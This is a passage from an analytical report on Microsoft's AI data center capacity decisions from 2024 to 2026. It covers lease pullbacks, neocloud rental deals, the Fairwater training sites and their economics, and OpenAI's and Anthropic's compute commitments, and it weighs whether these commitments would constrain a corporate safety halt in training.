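Microsoft has already turned away training work on a large scale from one customer, OpenAI. That is the most likely reason Microsoft gave up a large amount of planned data center capacity between late 2024 and April 2025. By October 2025 it was short of capacity and signing some of its biggest deals yet.

### What the analysts found

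In late December 2024, Microsoft paused the later phases of its data center campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. It kept building the first phase and still planned to spend $3.3 billion there by the end of 2026, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*.

On 21 February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled US leases totalling "a couple of hundred megawatts". The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, and one large site can draw a few hundred megawatts. The analysts also found that Microsoft had dropped several deals of about 100 megawatts each and allowed agreements for bigger sites, totalling over a gigawatt, to lapse, as Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*.

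On 26 March, TD Cowen gave a larger figure, saying that over six months Microsoft had abandoned projects in the US and Europe that would have used 2 gigawatts, according to *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025). At the pace Nadella reported for spring 2026, Microsoft would add that much in about six months. The total probably includes most of what TD Cowen found in February, so the two sets of figures should not be added together.

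In April, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) listed more sites where Microsoft had halted talks or delayed development, in Indonesia, the UK, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin. A few days later, Microsoft confirmed that it was halting a $1 billion plan for three sites in Licking County, Ohio, and would reserve two of them for farmland (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*). The construction magazine ENR reports that a contractor had only begun clearing land for the first building, a $420 million project due to open in 2027, and that Microsoft had not announced contractors for the other two sites.

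The Ohio halt is the best documented of these decisions because Microsoft announced it. TD Cowen learned of most of the others through channel checks, in which analysts ask companies in the supply chain what they are seeing. A developer knows whether Microsoft has signed or dropped an agreement, often long before the public does, but it cannot see Microsoft's forecasts and may not know why a deal fell through. The analysts said they had less detail about the reasons than they wanted and could not tell whether some agreements were canceled or only delayed.

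Microsoft declined to comment on the February note. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft had moved away from some of its agreements with CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and counted Microsoft as its largest customer. CoreWeave denied in March that it had seen any cancellations. Microsoft almost certainly pulled back, but the 2 gigawatts is one brokerage's estimate.

### Most of the capacity was not yet under lease

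Before Microsoft leases a data center, it usually signs a preliminary agreement with the developer, called a statement of qualifications. If Microsoft lets the agreement lapse, the developer loses a tenant it was expecting but normally cannot demand rent. Getting out of a signed lease is harder, because Microsoft needs either the landlord's consent or a reason allowed under the contract.

According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, TD Cowen suspected that Microsoft was using delays to buildings and power connections as grounds for cancelling leases, and compared this with what Meta did in 2022. If so, the landlords' delays gave Microsoft a way out that it would not otherwise have had.

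Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* reports that the 2 gigawatts were pending leases. TD Cowen added that Microsoft had also cancelled or deferred some existing leases during the previous month, but Bisnow gives no total, so the only figure for signed leases is the couple of hundred megawatts from February, about a tenth of the 2 gigawatts.

The 2025 pullbacks are weaker evidence of flexibility than they first appear. Microsoft dropped many plans within months, but it had kept the right to drop most of them. We can therefore infer little about whether it could get out of the $329.1 billion of leases that it had signed but not yet started by June 2026.

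Microsoft replied publicly that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but would grow strongly in all regions. It said it would still spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. That spending plan didn't contradict TD Cowen, because a company that drops a site before construction saves money mainly in later years. The first Ohio building, for example, would have been under construction until 2027.

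### Why Microsoft pulled back

TD Cowen first said Microsoft was cancelling leases because it had secured more capacity than it now expected to need. Within three days, the analysts added that OpenAI was shifting towards other suppliers, including Oracle. By March, they attributed the drop in new leasing largely to Microsoft's decision not to support additional OpenAI training, though they still took the cancellations as a sign of oversupply.

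The two explanations are compatible. TD Cowen believed that Microsoft had leased more capacity than any other company in 2023 and early 2024, when Microsoft's forecasts assumed more work for OpenAI. In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that OpenAI could build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new OpenAI work but no longer had to plan for all of it. Some of the sites it had planned to use for OpenAI would then have been surplus.

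The surplus would have been worst where capacity was, in TD Cowen's words, "not fungible to cloud". A site planned for training very large models can be far from cities, while many ordinary cloud customers want computers nearby. Microsoft may have had too few data centers open and too many planned in the wrong places, which could explain why Hood described a shortage of power and space in January, only weeks before the analysts described a surplus.

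Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the pullback looked like "business as usual". He argued that a company spending $80 billion a year will move in and out of leases, and that many of these had never been signed. He was right about the contracts, but he was responding to the February note, and his explanation is less convincing for 2 gigawatts than for a few hundred megawatts. The explanation from Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's cloud operations, is also less convincing at the larger scale. She wrote that a project of this size needed "agility and refinement" and that investment would follow business priorities and customer demand. That is probably true, but it would explain almost any change of plan.

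The decision about OpenAI is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for the timing, and TD Cowen's earlier checks had linked the paused part of the Wisconsin campus to OpenAI. Oversupply may still have played a part if Microsoft underestimated demand from its other customers. Nadella later said that he did not want too many buildings designed for one generation of chips, and this could also be true of some sites.

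None of these accounts mentions safety. Craig Ellis, an analyst at B. Riley Securities, came closest when he told O'Brien that OpenAI was putting ever more advanced AI first and that Microsoft might not have been moving in the same direction. Ellis was describing a difference in business strategy, not restraint. That difference didn't last, because by November 2025 Suleyman had a team working towards superintelligence.

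### Where the capacity went

Microsoft's withdrawal slowed its own expansion much more than the industry's. TD Cowen's checks suggested that Google took over some of the abandoned capacity abroad and that Meta did the same in the US. In February, its analysts had already judged that OpenAI's shift to other suppliers was "net neutral" for data center demand outside the big companies' own sites.

How much less than 2 gigawatts the industry lost depends on what Google and Meta would otherwise have leased. Suppose they took 1.5 of the 2 gigawatts. If they would otherwise have leased nothing, the industry lost only half a gigawatt. If those leases replaced half a gigawatt they would have leased elsewhere, the industry lost a full gigawatt. But when sites with power are scarce, another company will probably take whatever Google and Meta pass up, which reduces the loss. Nobody has published the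 figures needed to settle this.

Ohio was different because Microsoft owned the land. No rival could move in without Microsoft's consent, so reserving two sites for farmland did remove planned capacity, at least for a while. Google and Meta were also investing in Licking County and might have used some of the electricity that Microsoft no longer needed. Still, a company that wanted to slow the whole race could do more by keeping its own sites empty than by dropping leases, because a dropped lease lets the next company in line take the site. Keeping a site empty costs money, though, while dropping a lease saves it.

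### The shortage of late 2025

In July 2025, Hood expected Microsoft's capacity shortage to ease during the fiscal year that had just begun. On the October earnings call, she told analysts, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." She said the company knew it was behind and needed to spend, and that the shortage would last until at least June 2026.

Customers had signed up faster than Microsoft expected. Its contracted but undelivered revenue had grown by 51% in a year to $392 billion, not counting OpenAI's new $250 billion commitment. Capex for the quarter was $34.9 billion, compared with a forecast of about $30 billion (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). Nadella planned to increase AI capacity by more than 80% within the fiscal year and to roughly double Microsoft's data center footprint in two years.

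The Wisconsin campus shows how complete the reversal was. Microsoft had paused part of it in December 2024. By autumn 2025 it had announced the campus as Fairwater, and Nadella said it would grow to 2 gigawatts, the same capacity TD Cowen thought Microsoft had given up across two continents.

The pullback is unlikely to have caused the shortage, because new data centers take years to build and few of the sites that Microsoft dropped in early 2025 could have been running by October. It is more likely to have reduced Microsoft's capacity from 2026 onwards. At the $11 billion a year that Azure was earning per gigawatt in September 2026, 2 gigawatts would bring in about $22 billion a year once they were open and full. That gives a rough idea of what a wrong forecast can cost, though the true loss is probably smaller because Microsoft has since found other sites.

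### Renting from smaller cloud companies

Microsoft could not build quickly enough, so it rented from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in AI computing and had already secured chips and power. Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud business, said the company was in "land-grab mode" and had decided it did not want to be short of capacity, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft had committed more than $33 billion to neoclouds by early October 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) put the total at more than $60 billion on 4 November, two days before Suleyman published his essay rejecting the idea of a race.

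The table combines Bloomberg's figures with those from the news site BeBeez and from The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026).

| Company | When | Sum | What Microsoft gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | 2025 | About $23 billion, including $14 billion for Texas and $6.2 billion for Norway | About 200,000 Nvidia chips in the UK, Norway, Portugal and Texas |
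| Nebius | By October 2025 | Up to $17.4 billion | AI chips for five years |
| IREN | November 2025 | $9.7 billion | AI computing capacity |
| Lambda | November 2025 | Several billion dollars | An extension of an earlier contract |
| CoreWeave | Long-standing | Not given | AI computing capacity |

The first three add up to about $50 billion, which leaves at least $10 billion for Lambda, CoreWeave and any others.

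These contracts differ from the agreements that Microsoft had let lapse in the spring. A data center lease provides a building with power, and the tenant brings its own chips. A neocloud supplies the chips as well, so the customer can start sooner but pays for much more. Neocloud contracts can also be much harder to leave. Nebius's annual report shows that its deal is a take-or-pay contract, with nearly $7 billion, or 40% of the total, due upfront. Microsoft could not leave that contract without paying, and it signed it about six months after dropping plans that cost it little to leave.

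Tom's Hardware reports that the Nebius deal covers 100,000 chips for Microsoft's internal use, while Microsoft keeps its own data centers mainly for paying customers. This makes the contract more relevant to the safety doctrine than most. If Microsoft had to stop training a model on those chips, it would still pay an average of about $3.5 billion a year for them, whether or not it used them for something else.

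The extra capacity did not end the shortage. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft added nearly $50 billion of future data center leases, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). In June 2026, Microsoft turned to Amazon's cloud for more capacity because GitHub, its software development site, was growing so fast, according to Hale's *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (2026).

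### Late deliveries in 2026

Relying on neoclouds made Microsoft's pace depend on how quickly they could build. In July to September 2026, its capex was at least $4.8 billion below its forecast, and Hood blamed late deliveries by outside suppliers. Business Insider used satellite images to trace the problem to unfinished neocloud sites, according to *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

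Late deliveries reduce capex if they delay the start of finance leases, which seems likely here. Hood also lowered her forecast for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. The $5 billion cut is almost the same size as the shortfall, which suggests that she did not expect the suppliers to catch up by December.

This was a delay, not a decision to slow down. But Microsoft sometimes delays its own capacity by choice. CNBC reported that it had asked IREN for better networking equipment, which pushed the start of some services back to January or February 2027, according to EconoTimes. Microsoft was evidently willing to wait a few weeks for a better system even with customers queuing. That request concerned later deliveries, so it doesn't explain the September shortfall.

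### A second pullback, during a shortage

In the autumn of 2026, it emerged that Microsoft was dropping data center capacity again, even though its experience in 2025 seemed to give it reason to keep all it could get.

In October, Microsoft confirmed it had pulled out of a planned Nscale data center in Loughton, near London. British media reported that the site would have no grid power until the 2030s. Microsoft said the decision concerned a single site, and a person familiar with the contracts said Loughton was only a small part of its business with Nscale, according to AFP's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

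A larger case followed in November. Microsoft had declined an option to rent another 700 megawatts at Nscale's Texas campus (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports*, 2026). The option would have more than doubled Microsoft's Texas contract and brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars. The existing contract was unaffected.

Microsoft had also been switching off AI computing that it rented from Oracle, after choosing not to renew the contract. The equipment used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Microsoft's decision could suggest that AI chips lose their value quickly, but Oracle said it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at prices 20% above the original deal. Oracle has an interest in reporting high prices,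 but if its figures are typical, old chips can hold their value well while computing is scarce, and Microsoft would be under less pressure to earn back their cost in the first year or two. Neither the price nor the capacity of the Oracle contract is public, so it may not have been large.

These decisions seem to belong to a wider review. *微软重估AI算力租赁策略，退出多项高风险数据中心项目*, a 2026 article from the Chinese news outlet 财闻, puts Microsoft's commitments to outside cloud companies at more than $80 billion and links the review to the campaign against data centers in the US midterm elections. The elections cannot be the whole reason, because Microsoft confirmed its exit from Loughton two weeks before the vote and turned down the Texas option before Nscale filed for its share listing in September, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)放弃Nscale数百亿美元潜在扩容订单，AI数据中心建设与算力需求面临重新定价* (2026). CNBC reported that, as of early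 November, Microsoft had not decided which neoclouds to stop using.

So Microsoft will give up capacity it considers late, risky or outdated, even during a shortage. But in each known case it could leave easily, because the site had no power, it had not exercised its option, or the contract had ended. There is no sign that it has abandoned a take-or-pay contract like the one with Nebius. It also signed record amounts of new leases in the same year, so the cuts changed which suppliers it used more than how much it planned to build.

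### What the episode means for the three claims

The pullbacks and the later expansion support the revenue claim. Microsoft gave up sites when it no longer expected to fill them, and it bought capacity when customers had already signed contracts. It evidently cares a great deal about avoiding idle capacity. But in early 2025 it dealt with that risk by not building, while the lock-in argument is about data centers that already exist, for which Microsoft has to find something to sell.

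The evidence on the capability claim is mixed. Microsoft declined to support more of OpenAI's training, and Azure still grew by 40% in July to September 2025, so Microsoft could fill its data centers without hosting every large training run. But much of what it sold depended on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI kept improving with computing from other suppliers. Azure might have grown more slowly if nobody had trained better models. Microsoft also rented chips for its own teams while it was turning customers away, although no lease or investor required it to.

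The 2025 pullbacks provide almost no evidence on whether Microsoft's data center commitments override its safety doctrine. The doctrine dates from November 2025, so Microsoft had no stop rule to follow or break that spring. The 2026 cuts came after the doctrine, but the reported reasons for them are power supply, old chips and commercial risk. At most, the pullbacks and cuts show that Microsoft's leaders can change existing plans when they see a business reason to, and in both years the change saved money.

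The 2025 pullbacks might have made a safety halt harder to argue for inside Microsoft. Executives gave up capacity and within months were telling investors that they were behind. If engineers asked them to stop work on a promising model, the executives would know from experience how quickly caution can look like a mistake. But the company recovered easily from the pullbacks. Azure's growth rose from 40% to 48% over the following year, even though Google and Meta had taken some of the sites.

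## Whether Fairwater and similar sites could pay their way without more capable models

Microsoft recovered from the pullbacks because customers wanted almost all the computing it could offer. The Fairwater sites could be harder to keep in use, because Microsoft designed them to train frontier models. If they could do nothing else, a halt in training would leave tens of billions of dollars of equipment idle, giving Microsoft a strong reason to keep training. But Microsoft could stop training and still earn money from the sites if they can also run existing models for paying customers.

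### The two Fairwater sites in operation

The Wisconsin campus is in Mount Pleasant, on land where Foxconn had abandoned plans for a factory. Microsoft started up the equipment in April 2026 and announced in June that the first facility was fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). It is building a second facility next door, due in 2028. The village board has approved up to 15 data centers, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026).

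The Atlanta site, in nearby Fayetteville, has the same design and opened earlier, in October 2025. Microsoft did not reveal its cost or electricity use (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) mentions several identical sites under construction elsewhere in the US.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, official filings and company statements. The figures below come from its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), both updated in July. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Both sites use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

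| | Wisconsin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Microsoft | QTS, a developer, with Microsoft as tenant |
| Buildings running | 1 | 4 |
| Power for the computers | 369 megawatts | 636 megawatts |
| Computing power | 446,000 H100-equivalents | 769,000 H100-equivalents |
| Cost | $14.0 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Projection for 2028 | 2,263 megawatts, $85.7 billion | No change |

Other published costs for Wisconsin are much lower. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives $3.3 billion for the first facility, and Lee's *Microsoft AI data center faces Wisconsin lawsuit over noise and light pollution* (2026) gives $7.3 billion for the Fairwater project. Epoch AI's figure is presumably higher because it includes the chips. The sources nearly agree on power, which CRN puts at 337.6 megawatts.

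If built as projected, the Wisconsin campus would be the largest of the planned AI data centers that Epoch AI (2026) tracks. But five sixths of the projected cost is for buildings and chips that are not yet in service. The projected timing may also be too optimistic, since Epoch AI expected the second building to open in February 2027 and nine more by May 2028, while Microsoft gives 2028 for its second facility. Neighbours have filed a class action over noise, light, dust and truck traffic, which could slow the project further. Microsoft can therefore still change its mind about most of the campus, apart from whatever it has already ordered.

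### What makes them training sites

Training a large model is a single job that thousands of chips have to do together. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that each GPU processes its own slice of the training data and shares its results with all the others, and then they all update the model at the same time. If one connection is slow, the other GPUs sit idle until it catches up.

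Most of Fairwater's unusual features are meant to prevent such delays. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of up to 72 GPUs, which share memory and can work almost like one huge chip. Each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so the sites need liquid cooling. The buildings have two storeys, which shortens the cables between racks, and one network connects all the GPUs on a site to one another. A dedicated fibre network links Wisconsin with Atlanta, about 700 miles away, so that both can work on the same training run.

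An ordinary data center runs millions of separate applications. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, says that Fairwater is "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". If Fairwater could run only jobs like that, it would have very few possible users. Microsoft names OpenAI, its own superintelligence team, and Copilot, which mostly needs inference.

### Which parts are useful for inference

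Microsoft says it designed Fairwater "with fungibility in mind", so that the same chips can train models or serve customers. That is true of some parts of the site but not others.

The racks suit inference well. A model too big for one chip can be spread across a rack's 72 chips, which share memory. Microsoft advertises the racks by their speed at running a model, which it puts at 865,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per second. The cooling and power equipment is just as useful for inference, since busy chips need both whether they are training a model or running one.

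The network that joins the racks would be mostly wasted on a site that only ran inference. A customer's question usually needs one rack or a few, and racks that answer different customers don't need to exchange data. The fibre between sites also has far more capacity than inference requires, although Microsoft can use it to move work to wherever there are free chips. If these networks made up a tenth of the cost of the Wisconsin site, Microsoft would have spent $1.4 billion on equipment that inference largely doesn't need. That would be an expensive mistake, but the other nine tenths of the investment would still be useful.

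The GPUs in Atlanta lack the usual backup generators and batteries, which is a problem for serving customers. Microsoft left them out because it expects the local grid to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. A training run can restart from its last saved copy after an outage, but customers notice immediately if a service fails. Microsoft could redirect their requests only if another site had room. Epoch AI identified backup generators in satellite images of the Wisconsin site, so it may be better protected.

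Distance from customers matters less for AI data centers than for other cloud services. A signal takes about six milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre, while a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer. But a site in Wisconsin can't serve foreign customers who have to keep their data in their own country. On the October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft said that customers in 33 countries were developing cloud and AI services within their borders for this reason.

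Training has also become more like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training software rewards the better attempts, so a lot of the computing goes into running the model. Developers also run models to produce synthetic data for training other models. Microsoft says it expects Fairwater to do both, so its engineers have to plan for inference even at a training site.

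Ordinary cloud work, such as hosting email, would not justify the cost of a hall full of the most expensive GPUs. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the Atlanta site as built for training and serving frontier models, not for mixed cloud work. Nadella told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft's "fungible fleet" could also handle databases and streaming. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, and of the separate building for storage and CPUs that supports the Wisconsin chips.

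Microsoft's claim is convincing for a switch from training to inference, but much less so for a switch from AI to anything else. Fairwater commits Microsoft to selling AI computing of some kind, but not to continuing to train models. However, Microsoft was describing what the design allows, and moving a whole site from training to serving customers might be slower or more awkward in practice.

### What happens when newer chips arrive

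Fairwater's chips already have a successor. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks were running at Azure by July 2026, three months after the Wisconsin site started up.

Microsoft can't easily add a few new racks to an old training cluster, because the faster chips would spend much of their time waiting for the slower ones. It makes more sense to build a new cluster for the largest training runs and use the old one for smaller runs and inference. Fairwater's present chips would therefore probably be serving customers within a few years even if Microsoft never halted a model, and a safety halt would make that happen sooner.

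The old chips would face competition there too. In August, Nvidia began full production of a version of Vera Rubin designed for inference. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*, reports Nvidia's claim that it was four times as fast as the nearest alternative in a benchmark with very long inputs. That result is for one mid-sized model, and a faster system isn't necessarily cheaper to use.

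In Epoch AI's projection for Wisconsin, the first two buildings provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the nine planned for 2028 would provide about 2,400. The cost per megawatt stays the same, so the cost of each H100-equivalent falls from about $31,000 to $16,000, or roughly 29% a year. If this happens, anyone with the newer chips could undercut the first building's prices and still make a profit. Where electricity is scarce, Microsoft might replace working chips early, because new ones would do twice as much with the same power.

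### Whether today's models could fill the sites

Demand figures for 2026 suggest that Fairwater and similar sites could pay their way without more capable models, at least for now. Azure brought in $33.2 billion from July to September, the first quarter for which Microsoft has published the amount, according to Bishop. Azure grew 48%, up from 43% in the previous quarter. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Microsoft expected growth of up to 50% in the last three months of the year, with demand still above supply.

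Copilot is growing as well. On the July call, Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, and said it had added more than twice as many seats that quarter as in the one before. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had 50 million users. Customers are also starting to pay by use on top of a fixed price per seat, and the number of Copilot customers doing so grew by more than 75% in the September quarter, according to CRN.

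Microsoft would not need an enormous number of new customers to fill Fairwater. The two sites draw about one gigawatt, as much capacity as Microsoft added worldwide in April to June 2026. By Epoch AI's dates, more than two thirds of a gigawatt of Fairwater capacity opened in that quarter, and Azure customers were still waiting for capacity afterwards. Some or all of the new capacity may have gone to training, though, so the queue is evidence of demand but doesn't show that customers were already using Fairwater.

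Microsoft's backlog appears to have stopped growing. Its contracted but undelivered revenue was $678 billion in June and $677 billion in September, so new contracts roughly replaced what it delivered. New commercial bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier, which 凤凰网 attributes to one very large Azure order in the earlier period. Neither figure shows that demand is falling, but Microsoft needs demand to keep rising because it has to fill another gigawatt of capacity every quarter.

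A more serious problem is that all this demand arose while the models were improving. Some customers may have bought because of what the models could already do, and others because they expected better ones soon. Nobody knows how many would have bought less in a year without new models. Hood also said in October that token prices for high-quality models were higher than Microsoft had expected. Higher prices help anyone who owns chips, but they also suggest that customers will pay extra for quality, as the fourth step of the lock-in argument requires.

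### Smaller models need fewer chips

Microsoft's own models provide some evidence that the company could do without the most capable ones. Nadella said in July that MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small Microsoft model for writing code, was comparable in Excel to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, at a much lower cost. On GitHub Copilot, developers accepted more of MAI-Code-1-Flash's suggestions, and its median token use was 10% lower.

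These are Microsoft's own comparisons, and they cover common tasks, where a small model should do best. They leave out the tasks that still go to a frontier model, as some do in Nadella's security example. In that example, Microsoft's system matched the performance of Mythos, a much larger model from Anthropic, at half the cost by giving 90% of the tasks to the small MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and the other 10% to a frontier model. If customers buy the system because of how it handles that 10%, Microsoft still needs the frontier model, though it doesn't need a better one every year.

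Small models could also make Fairwater and similar sites harder to fill. Microsoft said that one of its voice models had cut the cost of GPUs in Dynamics 365, its business software, by 89%. If the cost reflects the number of chips in use, the same work now needs about a ninth of them, and usage would have to grow about ninefold to keep them all busy. During a shortage, Microsoft can sell the freed capacity to other customers, but in a glut it would add to the capacity already sitting unused.

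### If the price falls every year

The price of a token can fall a lot without reducing a data center's revenue. If the price halves while software improvements let each chip produce twice as many tokens, the chip earns as much as before, provided that customers buy the extra tokens. The example below holds output constant at first and changes only the price.

The $10 billion site described at the beginning consists of a $3 billion building that lasts 25 years and $7 billion of chips that last five, so depreciation is $1.52 billion a year. If electricity, staff and maintenance add another $480 million, the total cost is $2 billion a year. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, $10 billion buys about 264 megawatts, which would earn $2.9 billion a year at Azure's average of $11 billion per gigawatt. Revenue is therefore about $3 billion a year, assuming that the site stays full and nobody, including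 Microsoft's rivals, releases a better model. The rates at which the price falls are also assumptions.

| Yearly fall in price | Revenue, year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Five-year total | After $10 billion in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $15.0 billion | +$5.0 billion |
| 10% | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $12.3 billion | +$2.3 billion |
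| 25% | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $9.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 50% | $3.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $5.8 billion | −$4.2 billion |

The site breaks even if the price falls by about 20% a year. Investors would want a profit, and if they expect a return of 8% a year on the money still tied up in the site, the price can fall by only about 8% a year.

Azure's average earnings per gigawatt include ordinary cloud services. A site full of AI chips costs more to build than most data centers, so it probably earns more per gigawatt too. If the site earned $4 billion in its first year, it would break even with prices falling about 36% a year. Whether it breaks even depends as much on the starting price as on how fast the price falls.

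Better software would also help. If each chip produced 20% more every year and customers bought all of it, revenue would fall by only 10% a year even if prices fell 25% a year, and the site would make money. Microsoft has reported much larger gains, raising output per GPU by more than 30% in one quarter of 2025 for two OpenAI models and quadrupling the throughput of Copilot's workloads in the first half of 2026. But rivals are making similar improvements, which is one reason prices fall, so Microsoft would probably have to pass much of the benefit on to customers.

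The top row may be closest to the truth for now, since Oracle reported higher prices for old chips and Hood cited spot prices as a sign of scarcity. The lower rows would become realistic if the shortage ended, or once cheaper chips like those in Epoch AI's projection were plentiful.

Even then, Microsoft would not have to close the site or train a better model to keep it open. In the 25% case, the site still earns almost twice its running costs in the fifth year. Microsoft would keep the chips running, report a disappointing return and decide whether to spend another $7 billion on new ones, and it might well buy fewer. Revenue drops below running costs only in the 50% case, in the fourth year, and the sensible response then is to switch the chips off.

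### If customers leave for better models

The example assumes all progress stops. If Microsoft stopped improving its own models while rivals continued, it could lose customers as well as revenue per customer. Suppose the price falls by 10% a year and a tenth of the remaining customers leave each year, with nobody to replace them. Revenue then falls by 19% a year, and the site only just covers its costs.

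Customers can leave more easily than they used to. In July, Microsoft said the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Easy swapping would help Microsoft withdraw an unsafe model, but it also lets customers drop a Microsoft model as soon as a better one appears. We can't infer from the fivefold increase how often they do, since a customer that uses two models may just want a cheap one and a good one.

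Nadella doesn't seem to believe that existing models would be enough in the long run. When he explained in October 2025 why Microsoft had turned some customers away, he said it had to fund its own research and model capability because "that's what's going to differentiate us" (CRN). His concern was competition, and he didn't mention needing to fill Microsoft's data centers.

The example also gives a rough estimate of how much better models could add to the sites' earnings. Suppose the price would fall by 25% a year without better models but stay steady with regular improvements. With those improvements, the $10 billion site would earn $5.8 billion more over five years. The two Fairwater sites cost about $38 billion, so the difference for them would be around $22 billion, more than twice the top of the projected cost range for the next generation of training runs. That supports the capability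 claim, because Microsoft has a good financial reason to want better models even if Fairwater could cover its costs without them. But Microsoft would earn the money whoever trained those models, as long as they ran on its chips.

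## Whether the contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic tie Microsoft to the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, and together they have promised to pay Microsoft close to $300 billion for computing over the coming years. These contracts let Microsoft profit from better models that it didn't build, but they also require it to supply two of the companies competing hardest to build them.

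### What the two labs have promised to buy

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services as part of a deal in which Microsoft supported its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) lists the main terms, but not an end date, a yearly minimum or what OpenAI would owe if it needed less.

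The companies revised their agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) did not mention the $250 billion promise in its announcement, *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, but it appears to remain in force. Microsoft still reported it in its annual report for the year to June 2026, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP.

Anthropic has committed to spend less than OpenAI, on clearer terms. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The commitment has since grown. Herrera, citing Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, reports that Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, however much computing it uses. That averages about $6.8 billion a year.

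Anthropic has promised SpaceX almost the same total, nearly $45 billion over three years, but either company can end that contract with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX can therefore count on only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion at $1.25 billion a month, while Microsoft can count on the full $44.9 billion if Anthropic is able to pay.

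### How much of Microsoft's revenue comes from OpenAI

Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted revenue, or roughly $281 billion. Three months earlier, when an analyst asked Hood about customer concentration in the backlog, she said it covered numerous products and customers of all sizes, CRN reported. But the backlog at that time did not yet include the $250 billion. The January total is net of reserves, which presumably means Microsoft has subtracted some of what it doubts it will collect, though Hood did not say how much.

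OpenAI accounted for roughly 37% of Microsoft's $678 billion in contracted revenue in June 2026. This estimate assumes that OpenAI's contracts were worth about $29 billion in June 2025, the same amount that the January figures imply for the end of 2024. Total contracted revenue in June 2025 was about $368 billion, so other customers would have accounted for $339 billion. Microsoft said in July 2026 that contracted revenue without OpenAI had grown by 25% in a year, which would bring it to $424 billion and leave about $254 billion for OpenAI.

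The share has probably fallen because OpenAI is using up its commitment while other customers sign new contracts. Hood said in July that all of the quarter's growth in contracted revenue came from outside the frontier model companies. If September's $677 billion total already includes all of Anthropic's $44.9 billion, Anthropic makes up another 7% of it.

OpenAI's share of the revenue Microsoft has earned is much smaller. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, including revenue-sharing payments, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In July to September 2026 it took in $10 billion from OpenAI, more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). The table also includes an estimate from *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*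 (Corden, 2026). The cloud percentages are upper limits, because Microsoft may not count everything OpenAI pays as cloud revenue.

| Measure | Period | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue | December 2025 | About 45% |
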